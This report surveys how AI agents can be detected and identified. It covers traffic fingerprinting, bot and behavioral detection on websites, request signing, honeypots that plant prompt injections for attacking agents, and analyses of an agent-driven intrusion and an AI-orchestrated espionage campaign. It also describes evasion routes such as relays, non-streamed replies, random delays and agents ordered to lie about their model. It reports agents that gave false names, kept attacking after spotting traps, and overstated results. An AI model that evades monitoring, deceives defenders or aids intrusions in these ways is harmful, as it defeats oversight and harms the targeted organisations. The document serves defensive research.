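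Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognizes the whole serving system, not just the model. The smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for a given model but took eight different values across the ten models. They think this pattern may come from the way the server streams, ends or labels a reply. If they are right, a stolen copy of a model could have a different fingerprint from the original once it ran on someone else's server.

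Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents, all using the same small model, and tried to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was working on. Balanced accuracy was about 85%. With traffic from only one agent, it fell to 66.5% when the agents communicated directly with each other and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. An observer who misses part of a team's traffic may therefore still be able to identify the team's task.

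### Malicious tasks that resemble ordinary ones

The ANT dataset of Li and colleagues is closer to the problem a security team faces, because the researchers recorded the traffic of the computers the agents ran on. It contains 3,114 runs of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on two cloud servers. The agents worked on 20 tasks, three of which were forms of misuse: writing attack code, trying to escape a restricted programming environment, and breaking into a deliberately vulnerable website.

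Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods with the addresses hidden, so the methods had to rely on the traffic's pattern. In the main test, the methods had to classify each run as malicious or not. The table gives results for four of the methods, with counts calculated from the published rates, and for a hypothetical detector that never raises an alarm.

| Method | Malicious runs found, of 20 | Harmless runs flagged, of 189 | Accuracy |
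|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| TFusion | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

All 13 methods had an accuracy above 90%, but that means little because a method that flagged no runs would score 90.4%. Seven of the 13 found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

Most of the misses involved two of the three kinds of misuse, attack code and attempted escape. Four methods, including TFusion, caught nearly every attack on the website but no cases of the other two. An attack on a website generates its own traffic, such as scans and repeated login attempts. An agent that writes attack code sends about the same traffic as one that writes ordinary code, because the difference is in the text, which encryption hides. Even the website attacks would be hard to interpret in practice, since a company's approved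 security test could produce the same traffic.

Some methods did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the runs unfolded, such as repeated attempts to get around a restriction. But the training data included other runs of the same three tasks, so the methods may instead have learned to recognize those tasks rather than malicious behavior in general.

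The other two tests were harder. In one, the methods had to identify which of five types of work a run involved. The best was right in 72.7% of runs and the worst in 43.1%, while always guessing the most common type would have scored 34%. In the other, eight of the methods had to identify individual steps in a run, such as a search or an installation, from 47 kinds of step. They were right between 36% and 46% of the time.

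### How many alarms would be real

None of these studies included traffic from people browsing or from ordinary software updating itself. AgentPrint distinguishes one GPT from another, the September benchmark distinguishes one model from another, and ANT's harmless runs all come from AI agents. The studies therefore don't measure how often a classifier would mistake ordinary traffic for an agent's, which is the false positive rate a company would need to know.

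The importance of that rate is easy to illustrate. Suppose that a detector had 97.7% recall and a 2.3% false positive rate, and that one in 10,000 flows belonged to a rogue agent. (A flow is the two-way traffic of a single connection.) Using the formula from the first section, the share of alarms that are real is:

(0.977 × 0.0001) / (0.977 × 0.0001 + 0.023 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.4%

If a detector caught 97.7% of rogue flows and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others, then in a million flows, 100 of them rogue, it would find about 98 of those and raise about 23,000 false alarms. These rates are only illustrative, because the benchmark's 97.7% is the average recall for identifying a model from among ten, and nobody has shown that a detector of rogue agents would do as well.

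Deep Fingerprinting's results on ANT are more relevant because they come from an actual search for misuse. If one agent run in 10,000 were malicious, about 0.8% of its alarms would be real. That share could be from about 0.2% to 6%, because the false positive rate is based on two false alarms in 189 runs.

A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more agents. McDonald and Bar Or estimated this tradeoff for 28 language models, using classifiers trained to pick out chatbot conversations about the legality of money laundering. They assumed that one conversation in 10,000 was on this topic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of these conversations with no false alarms. If the eavesdropper tried to find 50%, they projected that about 10% or less of the alarms would be real for nine of those 17 models.

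The projection of no false alarms is probably too optimistic. McDonald and Bar Or collected 11,716 background questions. Even if all of them had been in the test and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be high enough that only about 7% of alarms were real. They warn that their figures extrapolate from a much less imbalanced test.

Low recall matters less for an agent that runs all day, because the detector has many chances to catch it. If the detector has a 20% chance of catching each interaction and those chances are independent, it will catch at least one of ten interactions 89% of the time. The chances may not be independent, however, because a classifier that misses a repeated task once may miss it every time.

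### Agents outside the training data

All of these classifiers learn from labeled examples, and a security team usually won't have any from the rogue agent it is looking for. A classifier trained on traffic from ten models will attribute an eleventh model's traffic to one of those ten unless its designers have added an "unknown" option.

The September benchmark includes some changes of this kind. The classifier remained accurate with a longer list of models, scoring 92.2% with twenty to choose from. It did worse when conditions changed after training. Adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, reduced it to between 75% and 89%. For the teams of agents, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier had trained on teams with a central planner and had to recognize the tasks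 of teams without one, or the reverse. These scores are all far above chance, so the fingerprints carry over to some extent. But nobody made these changes to avoid detection, and a new agent might differ in several of these ways at once.

The team could look for any unusual traffic without having examples of the rogue agent. But it would need a reliable baseline of normal traffic, which approved agents will make more varied.

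### Relays and the position of the recorder

If an agent connects directly to a known model provider, a list of addresses identifies the provider more easily than any classifier. Fingerprinting is most useful when the address does not reveal the provider, as with the unlisted relay that Canale and Soulis used to defeat their own detector. The methods tested on ANT and in the September benchmark worked without addresses, so in principle they could recognize model traffic from an unfamiliar server.

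However, none of the studies tested a relay. A relay that forwards each piece of a reply immediately should preserve much of the pattern. One that waits for the complete reply before sending it would erase the timing of the tokens, leaving the total size and the pauses between replies. A VPN, which carries all of a computer's traffic through a single encrypted connection, would make it harder to separate one agent's traffic from the rest.

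The recorder must also be on the path between the agent and the model. A company can't record traffic from a laptop at home unless the laptop connects through the company's network. If an agent on a rented server attacks someone, the victim can't record the model's replies, because they travel between that server and the model provider. Fingerprinting that traffic is possible only at the server, at the provider, or on the networks between them.

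### Padding and batching

Model providers have begun to disguise their traffic to protect users' privacy. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack, OpenAI and Microsoft started adding text of random length to each streamed piece of a reply. Others, including Google and Anthropic, send several tokens at a time, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably for efficiency rather than privacy.

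McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of such defenses on their own attack. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall and is 100% for a perfect classifier. For GPT-4o mini, the defenses had these effects:

| Defense | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
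| Injected fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The defenses worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. Adding fake packets lowered the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% in a test that used only packet sizes, but typically doubled or tripled the amount of data.

These experiments concern the topic of a chat, but an agent's tools may leave a pattern that padding doesn't hide. Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment with teams of agents gives a rough idea of how much information would remain. When they removed every statistic that depended on size or volume, as if padding had worked perfectly, the classifier still identified the kind of task with a balanced accuracy of 54% to 59%.

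A simpler option for a home-made agent is to ask the provider not to stream. The reply then arrives in one piece, which has no drawback for the agent because no person is waiting to read the first words. The studies don't report how well their methods work on such traffic.

### Agents that send no model traffic

When an agent runs its model locally, the network carries no streamed replies to fingerprint. Other traffic may remain, such as web pages the agent opens or packages it installs.

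Li and colleagues came closest to testing this case when they removed the model calls from ANT's recordings and retrained eight methods on the remaining traffic. The methods identified the type of work with 39% to 63% accuracy, on average about four percentage points lower than with all the traffic. That loss is modest, but the methods only had to classify what an agent was doing. Detecting the agent would require distinguishing its downloads from those of a person or an ordinary script, which is the problem of behavioral twins again.

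If the agent works only on local files, there is even less traffic to record. The best chance to detect it from network traffic may come before it starts, when the computer downloads several gigabytes of model weights, although a developer's machine may download that much on an ordinary day.

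## Telling agents from people on websites

Even an agent that leaves no model traffic on the network has to open web pages to shop, post or look something up. The website receives those requests, and a script in its pages can record what the visitor does.

A site's owner may want to know whether a visitor is automated, which model is driving it, and whether the site permits it. Whether a visitor is automated doesn't determine whether it is permitted. Sites usually welcome search engine crawlers, which are automated, but not a person who logs in with a stolen password.

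### What bot detection checks

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, cite estimates that bots produce 30% to 50% of web traffic, so websites had reasons to look for them long before agents existed. The usual checks are:

- **Address reputation.** Services keep lists of internet addresses that belong to data centers or have a record of abuse. Most people browse from a home, office or phone connection.
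- **Browser fingerprint.** A script reads out details such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores. Contradictory details suggest a program in disguise.
- **Challenges.** A CAPTCHA is a puzzle or checkbox meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer do a calculation, which costs little for one visit and a lot for a million.
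- **Behavior.** Scripts can also record how the visitor moves the mouse, scrolls and types.

Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which asks bots to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary.

Fayolle and colleagues set up decoy sites with different defenses and, in early 2026, sent 12 tools, including six agents, to the sites. An agent succeeded if it got in and submitted a form. The table gives results for two agents and two older kinds of bot: cURL, which downloads pages without a browser, and Playwright, which runs a browser from a fixed script.

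| Defense | cURL | Playwright | ChatGPT Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Got in | Got in | Got in | Got in |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (scores visitors in the background) | Blocked | Got in | Got in | Got in |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | Blocked | Blocked | Got in | Got in |
| Anubis (proof of work) | Blocked | Got in | Got in | Got in |
| Cloudflare Turnstile (checks the browser) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Got in |
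| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | Got in | Got in | Got in | Got in |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome (running Sonnet 4.5) got past every defense, including two combinations of several defenses. Both control an ordinary Chrome browser on the user's computer, so their connections have the user's IP address and Chrome's TLS handshake. The browser also completes any proof-of-work calculation automatically. Both agents solved the CAPTCHA by clicking its button, as a person would.

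IP address reputation is weak evidence for detecting agents, even those that run in the cloud. ChatGPT Agent mostly arrived from addresses listed as data centers, but Browser Use and Skyvern sent their traffic through home connections on more than 30 networks each. cURL got past Cloudflare's free blocking because it was running at a university and the blocking acted only on known data centers.

Disguising an agent sometimes made it easier to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA in its normal mode but failed in its "stealth" mode, which connected from blacklisted addresses. Crawl4AI, another agent, reported an older browser version than the one it was running, and a script in the page could read the real version.

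Fayolle and colleagues also trained a classifier on a combination of IP addresses, TLS handshakes and browser fingerprints. It identified the agents, scripted browsers and human visitors with 99.3% accuracy. However, the human visitors were the researchers, using two laptops, so the classifier may have learned features specific to those machines.

### How agents type, scroll and click

A browser fingerprint mostly describes a computer, which an assistant in someone's browser shares with its user. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) therefore also studied behavior. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and had seven agents carry out tasks there about 1,000 times each. For comparison, 56 undergraduates contributed 546 runs.

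Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place where it clicked, whereas the students' pointers moved continuously. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Those that typed averaged less than ten milliseconds between keys, far less than any student's average. Three pasted their text instead, and one of these, ChatGPT Agent, used the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

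A classifier had to identify each visitor as a specific agent or as a person. It reached an average F1 of 0.82 using only browser fingerprints and 0.999 using only behavior, and it made no mistakes using both.

That perfect score comes from a small test. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of the runs for testing, including about 110 human ones, and zero errors in 110 runs is compatible with a false positive rate of almost 3%. If one visit in 100 came from an agent, as few as 27% of the alarms might be real, even if the detector caught every agent. The public is also more varied than a group of undergraduates. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager or navigates by keyboard may look more like an agent than the students did.

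The classifier did worse on a kind of task missing from its training data. F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the classifier used behavior alone, but stayed above 0.93 when it used both kinds of evidence. These scores also count cases where it mistook one agent for another, so they don't show how often it mistook a person for an agent.

Detection also takes time. Accuracy stopped improving after about one minute with both kinds of evidence and after three minutes with behavior alone. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site that relied on behavior alone might not reach its highest accuracy until the agent was leaving. Kang and colleagues, who combined network and behavioral evidence in a similar study, report an F1 of just over 60% after a visitor's first three requests.

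None of these agents tried to look human. The jumping pointer is a feature of the current software, and a programmer could add curved mouse movements and slower typing. Claude for Chrome switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys when instructed to, although it pressed them less than a millisecond apart. An agent can also skip the browser and send requests directly, as cURL does. This would leave no behavior to record, but many of the simpler defenses would stop it.

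### Identifying the model behind an agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ask whether a site that already knows a visitor is an agent can tell which model is choosing the agent's actions. They present this mainly as a danger to users, because a hostile site could then choose an attack known to work on that model. A site trying to trace a rogue agent could use the same method to decide which model provider to contact.

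The researchers' script records every click and its position, every scroll, every keypress and every move to another page, all timed to the millisecond. A site owner could include such a script in any page. The researchers didn't own the sites they used, Wikipedia and Amazon, so they inserted the script into the pages as the agents' browsers opened them. They ignored addresses and browser fingerprints.

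The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and nine open-weight models that they ran themselves. All 14 used the same harness, Midscene.js, which sends screenshots to the model and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. Each model received 600 questions to research on Wikipedia and 450 products to find on Amazon, with the tasks for each site divided into two sets.

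The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the median pause between events, the spread of the click positions and the share of keypresses on keys like Enter. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on half of the sessions and tested it on a quarter. The table gives the average F1 over the models.

| Test sessions | Average F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks as in training | 73–79% | 7% |
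| Same, first 10 events only | 27% | 7% |
| Same, first 50 events only | 56% | 7% |
| Same, first 100 events only | 72% | 7% |
| Other set of tasks on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| Other website | 26–30% | 7% |
| Other harness (six models) | 10–21% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets.

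Every keypress counts as an event, so a long search phrase can account for dozens of the hundred. Still, much of the visit would be over before a site could identify the model with any confidence.

The classifier's accuracy depends most on the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on Midscene.js and tested it on the same models in Browser Use, or the reverse, it did about as well as guessing. Training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 74% and 81%. The method therefore recognizes a model in a particular harness, and it may fail on a home-made agent, whose harness would not be in any site's training data.

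To test detection of unseen models, the researchers left one model out of the training data at a time and checked whether the classifier could flag its sessions as unknown. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random session from the unknown model looks less familiar than a random session from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was easy to identify after training, scored 0.38 on one of the shopping sets, meaning its sessions tended to look more familiar to the classifier than those of the models it had trained on.

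Pauses between actions were the most informative features, so adding random delays of up to a few seconds sharply lowered the classifier's scores. Training on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss, because the classifier then relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. Prompting agents to browse in a fixed way had a similar effect. In a test with four models, it lowered F1 from 92% to 44%, and retraining raised F1 to 96%.

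Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that neither disguise gives robust protection. That is right for popular products, because a site can collect labeled sessions from them with the same disguise and retrain its detector. A site usually can't do this for a rogue agent, so the scores before retraining better indicate how well it would detect one.

A copied model on someone else's servers might also have different pauses. The researchers changed the software that served three open-weight models, and the classifier still reached an F1 of 83% to 84%. They didn't vary the processor type or server location.

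### Agents that sign their requests

Honest operators can make all this guesswork unnecessary by having their agents identify themselves. Any program can claim a name, so the claim needs proof. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method known as Web Bot Auth:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on its own website.
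2. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, and adds a header that says where to find the published key.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature, which only the holder of the secret key could have made.

The signature must cover the site's address and an expiry time. Covering the page requested and the content of the request is optional, according to TinyFish, a company newsletter that explains the scheme. A valid signature can therefore prove who sent a request without covering what the request asks for.

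In September 2026, Web Bot Auth was not yet a standard but a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes internet protocols. The draft's authors were from Cloudflare and Google. The *Web Bot Auth* page from Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, lists OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus among the operators that sign their requests, and Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai among the companies that support checking the signatures. But of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern and OpenAI's own Atlas browser didn't use it. All four ran on the user's computer, where a signing key would be harder to keep secret than on a company's own servers.

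Operators may also have little to gain from signing. Unless sites give signed agents better access than unsigned ones, signing mainly makes an agent easier to block. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only one of the seven agents, Manus, failed to complete its tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself.

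Even if signing became widespread, sites would still have to identify unsigned visitors, which is the harder part of the problem. An unsigned visitor may be a person, an old-fashioned bot, an assistant whose maker doesn't sign, or a test agent like those that posted on the German wiki. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 visits are by agents, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises about 36 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 79% of its alarms are correct. If 30 of the agents sign, the site can recognize them without the detector. Among the remaining visits, the detector raises about nine correct alarms and still about 10 false ones, so the share that are correct drops to about 48%.

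### Amazon against Perplexity

Recognizing an agent on a website doesn't establish whether it is authorized to be there. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Amazon didn't want such assistants in its store. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 a federal court in California barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's website while the case continued.

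Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law that punishes unauthorized access to computers. Law360's case summary, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, quotes Amazon calling Comet "a textbook violation". Perplexity had argued earlier, in its appeal against the ban, that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals.

On August 4 an appeals court lifted the ban. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on September 10. The underlying lawsuit goes back to the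 lower court.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such traffic. The decision was narrower, as the court limited it to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts of this case. The court left open other claims against Perplexity and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

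The dispute was about permission. The customer had approved the agent but the site had not, so better detection could not have resolved it. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that websites need a legal right to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, but that they will claim more of that right than they need.

If Amazon enforces its terms against customers, it will have to recognize the assistant after all. That may be harder than in the experiments, where either a person or an agent carried out each whole session. A Comet user can search for a product by hand, let the assistant compare prices and then take over to pay, in the same browser.

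## Recognizing agents that attack: honeypots, command logs and provider accounts

An agent that breaks into a server usually works through commands and network requests, so the victim has a log of its actions but no pointer movements to study. A person could have typed the logged commands, a script could have sent them in a preset order, or a language model could have composed them one at a time. Because scripts constantly attack computers on the public internet, it is harder to tell an agent from a script than from a person.

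### Signs that scripts share

| Sign in the victim's log | Would a script leave it? | Would a person leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands a second | Yes | No |
| Parallel attempts from many addresses | Yes | Only with software that spreads them |
| Comments that explain the next step | Only if its author wrote them in | Sometimes |
| Commands that reuse what earlier ones turned up | Only if its author programmed this | Yes |
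| Confident errors, such as a password that never existed | Yes, if it guesses passwords | Sometimes |
| Obedience to planted text that addresses a model | No | Rarely, and slowly |

Speed and parallel attempts therefore rule out a person at a keyboard but not a script. Errors are ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes Claude telling its operators that it had obtained credentials, which then didn't work. A victim might see this as a failed login, but password-guessing scripts also cause thousands of failed logins.

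The best evidence combines a sign that rules out people with one that rules out scripts. An intruder that understands what it reads and responds within two seconds is probably a model.

### Palisade's decoy

Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, describe a test built on this principle in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They used a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do. It imitated a badly secured server that accepted remote logins over SSH, the usual way to control a server by typed commands. They ran it on ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them names that suggested government systems.

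The test had three steps:

1. The login banner, the output of common commands and some files contained a message to any language model reading them. It asked the model to run a made-up command, *cat8193*, before continuing. In one version the command had to include the name of the first US president.
2. An intruder that complied received another request, such as a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its operator's instructions.
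3. Reworr and Volkov measured the response time. Their own test agents, built on GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas human testers needed several seconds to read and type.

Text that tries to steer a model in this way is called a prompt injection. An intruder that followed it counted as a potential agent, and one that also answered quickly counted as confirmed. Timing alone could not separate agents from ordinary bots, because most of the bots that visited the decoy also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

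The decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents in about three months. The post *Hunting for AI Hackers*, which gives a slightly earlier count, reports that only one of seven potential agents had passed both tests. One of the others often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person who happened to play along.

By December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 potential agents were separate attempts from seven addresses, two of them nearly identical, so there were probably no more than seven operators.

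That is one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions. At that rate, a test that wrongly flagged one interaction in 100,000 would produce about 12 false alarms for each real one. Planted text is useful here because a script is very unlikely to trigger it by accident.

The count is better read as a minimum for the number of attacking agents. The decoy covered only SSH servers open to everyone, and an agent targeting a particular company would have no reason to visit them. An agent that read the message and ignored it would look like an ordinary bot. Agents have probably become more likely to ignore such messages since 2024, as developers have trained models to resist prompt injection.

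### Asking for a name at the door

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) measured how newer models react to the same kind of message. They planted a request for the agent's model name on a decoy server and had five models attack the server in 30 runs. The agents replied 27 times, but never with their own name. Every agent recognized the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs usable for this question, the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operators. Planted text can still reveal that a model is present, but it can also reveal to the agent that the server is a decoy.

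Pasquini and colleagues replaced the planted message with a requirement. One of their traps poses as an MCP server, the kind of program that gives agents tools, and offers passwords and keys for a set of electrical substations. An agent that wants them goes through these steps:

1. It has to fill in a field for the name of its model before the server will open a session. The server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, and explains the required format without giving an example.
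2. It has to write several short documents, such as an operator's log entry and a risk assessment, as a company's rules for changing equipment might demand.
3. The researchers' software takes the first acceptable name that the agent gave. If there is none, the software compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

The rule about the first acceptable name is necessary because agents often give false names. About a third of the runs included at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models tested on this trap claimed at some point to be a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Grok 4.6 agent sent 123 connection requests under 41 names, only one of which was its own. Across three traps, an agent's first answer was right in 76% of runs, and its first acceptable answer was right in 89%.

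The writing comparison counts short strings of two to five characters and gives more weight to strings that few texts contain. It averages the results over everything the agent wrote and picks the closest known model m:

m = arg max cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

Here f is the average for the unknown agent, T_m is the average for samples from model m, and μ is the average over all the samples. The cosine is largest when the agent and the model differ from μ in the same direction.

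The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6 and several from DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran in three harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Only Claude Opus 5 also ran in a fourth, Claude Code. Each run had one of seven goals, from listing weaknesses to getting in unnoticed. The table shows the share of runs in which the software identified the model correctly. The change desk is a similar trap, made to look like an office that approves technical changes.

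| Evidence | Familiar conditions | Goal absent from training | Harness absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name, MCP trap | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Writing, MCP trap | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Both, MCP trap | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Declared name, change desk | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Writing, change desk | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Both, change desk | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does carry information. But most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their names. The rule for reading those names needs no training, so it can't do worse on an unfamiliar goal or harness, which makes the steady 90 to 92% weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

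The experiments did not test models that the defender had never seen. The writing comparison always picks the closest known model, so it would misidentify a new one. A declaration can still identify a new model. In a small deployment on the open internet, a trap identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although neither the model nor the harness had been in the experiments.

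An attacker can also order the agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to claim to be a different model, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the names they gave fell from 95% to 8%. Identifying the model from the agent's writing still worked in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% without the order. Both figures are well above the 54% in the main test, perhaps because this test used fewer models and a single goal.

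Pasquini and colleagues propose trusting the model name an agent gives only if the defender has writing samples from that model. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79% when agents were ordered to lie, because every false name in the test belonged to a model without samples. An attacker could defeat the check by falsely naming a model the defender does have samples from.

### Recognizing the harness

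The harness leaves different traces, because it decides how to run the commands that the model chooses. A further trap from the same study poses as a controller for a company's servers and measures three habits of the harness:

- **Masking.** A log on the trap displays three leaked credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide certain formats from the model, and an agent that then tries to log in with a shortened credential gives its harness away.
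- **Patience.** The trap holds one request open for 150 seconds and records when the harness gives up or moves on.
- **Order.** When the model asks for several checks at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them in turn.

These observations identified the right harness in 92% of runs across the four. Pasquini and colleagues based their rules on the source code of about twenty harnesses, so the trap can sometimes identify a harness that has never attacked it, but a home-made harness has no published settings to compare.

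All the intruders in these experiments were AI agents. The accuracy figures measure how well the traps identify an agent, and the study does not report how often they would mistake scripts or people for one. A conventional script would probably fail at the start because it cannot write a risk assessment on request.

### Whether agents fall for decoys

A honeypot works only while the agent takes it for a real system. *Honeyval* (2026) evaluated decoy websites whose responses come from a language model, and found that they largely fooled hacking agents and kept most of them busy longer than decoys with fixed rules did. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, argues that such decoys suit agents better than they suit other intruders, because simple bots don't need the realism and skilled people see through it.

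However, agents can learn to recognize honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment on open-source honeypots, whose code anyone can study. Rouxii, an agent for testing security, identified 19% of them without help and 97% after its instructions described what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues expect every trap to lose its value once it is public, and they have built a system in which AI agents design and test new ones. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses lures to draw an attacking agent into an isolated copy of a system.

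A decoy doesn't help a company if the intruder goes straight to the real servers. The company then has to work from ordinary logs, without answers to the test questions a decoy can include.

### Sysdig's intrusion of May 10, 2026

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig, a cloud security company, attributes to an agent. It was the first of its kind that Sysdig's researchers had captured. The intruder entered at 18:23 UTC through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code, and collected two sets of cloud credentials. About an hour later, it used them to fetch a login key for another server. It ran eight sessions there and copied an internal database between 19:30:30 and 19:32:23. Clark says the attack took under an hour, but the timestamps span 69 minutes.

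Clark asks whether the commands were written before the session or composed during it. He doesn't rely on speed to decide, and concedes that sophisticated scripts are also fast, run in parallel and spread their traffic over many addresses. Four other observations suggest that the commands were composed during the session.

The most persuasive evidence of an agent is that the intruder used what it had just found. It read a database password from a file and put it into the next commands, and it picked a secret from a list it had fetched 20 seconds earlier. A script could be programmed to do this, as Clark acknowledges, but its author would have had to foresee each step.

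The log also contains a Chinese comment that translates as "See what else we can do" above a block of commands. Clark argues that a prepared script has no internal monologue, but scripts often contain comments, and a model could have written this one in advance. Clark rules out a person because the commands came from six addresses at sub-second intervals, but elsewhere gives the pace as one block every ten seconds, which a person pasting prepared text could manage. The changing addresses don't exclude a person either, since the intruder's relay service assigned them automatically.

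The commands are formatted in a way that suits a model. They print separators between results, which makes the results easier to tell apart. They cut off long output and discard error messages, which leaves a model less text to read. Clark admits that well-made human scripts can have any one of these features and relies on finding five together. But the five are hardly independent, because someone who likes tidy output would tend to adopt several of them.

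The remaining observation is that the intruder may have guessed the name of a database table. The intruder requested six tables, and the list resembled the tables of Langflow, a program for building AI applications. But no release of Langflow has a table called *credential*, which was one of the six. Clark infers that a model guessed the name from general expectations. However, eight seconds before first requesting that table, the intruder had asked the database to list its tables, and Clark doesn't report the answer. If the answer included *credential*, the intruder didn't need to guess. The listing command, as Clark prints it, has misplaced quotation marks that would make it fail. If the intruder sent exactly that command, a guess is more likely.

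An agent is still the most likely explanation. A person pasting commands from a chatbot would leave a similar log, but would have had to paste eight blocks in under two minutes. Clark doesn't name a model, harness or operator, or say whose systems these were. Clark also doesn't say when anyone first noticed the intruder, so the dwell time is unknown.

Defenders may benefit more from detecting the theft than from recognizing that an agent is behind it. The intruder sent 12 requests for secrets in 22 seconds from 11 addresses, so counting requests per credential would have revealed all 12, while counting them per address would have shown no more than two from any one address. Clark recommends watching for what an intruder is trying to achieve, such as reading credentials or copying a database, because an agent can vary its commands on every target.

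### The espionage campaign in Anthropic's records

A model provider knows that a model is involved, because its logs consist of requests to its models, but it has to find the malicious customers among the ordinary ones. Request rate is also more informative to a provider than to a victim. Several requests a second to a website could come from any scanner, but at that rate to a model, a program must be calling the model in a loop.

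Anthropic recognized the September 2025 campaign as largely automated partly from the activity of the accounts behind it. At the campaign's peak, the accounts sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. They also sent Claude far more data than they got back as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. People stepped in mainly to approve decisions, such as moving from scanning a target to breaking in.

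To look harmless, the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They also divided the work among many accounts so that each request seemed routine. Anthropic runs classifiers trained to recognize hacking, alongside rules that match known patterns. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that one of these systems raised an alarm and people began to investigate at once.

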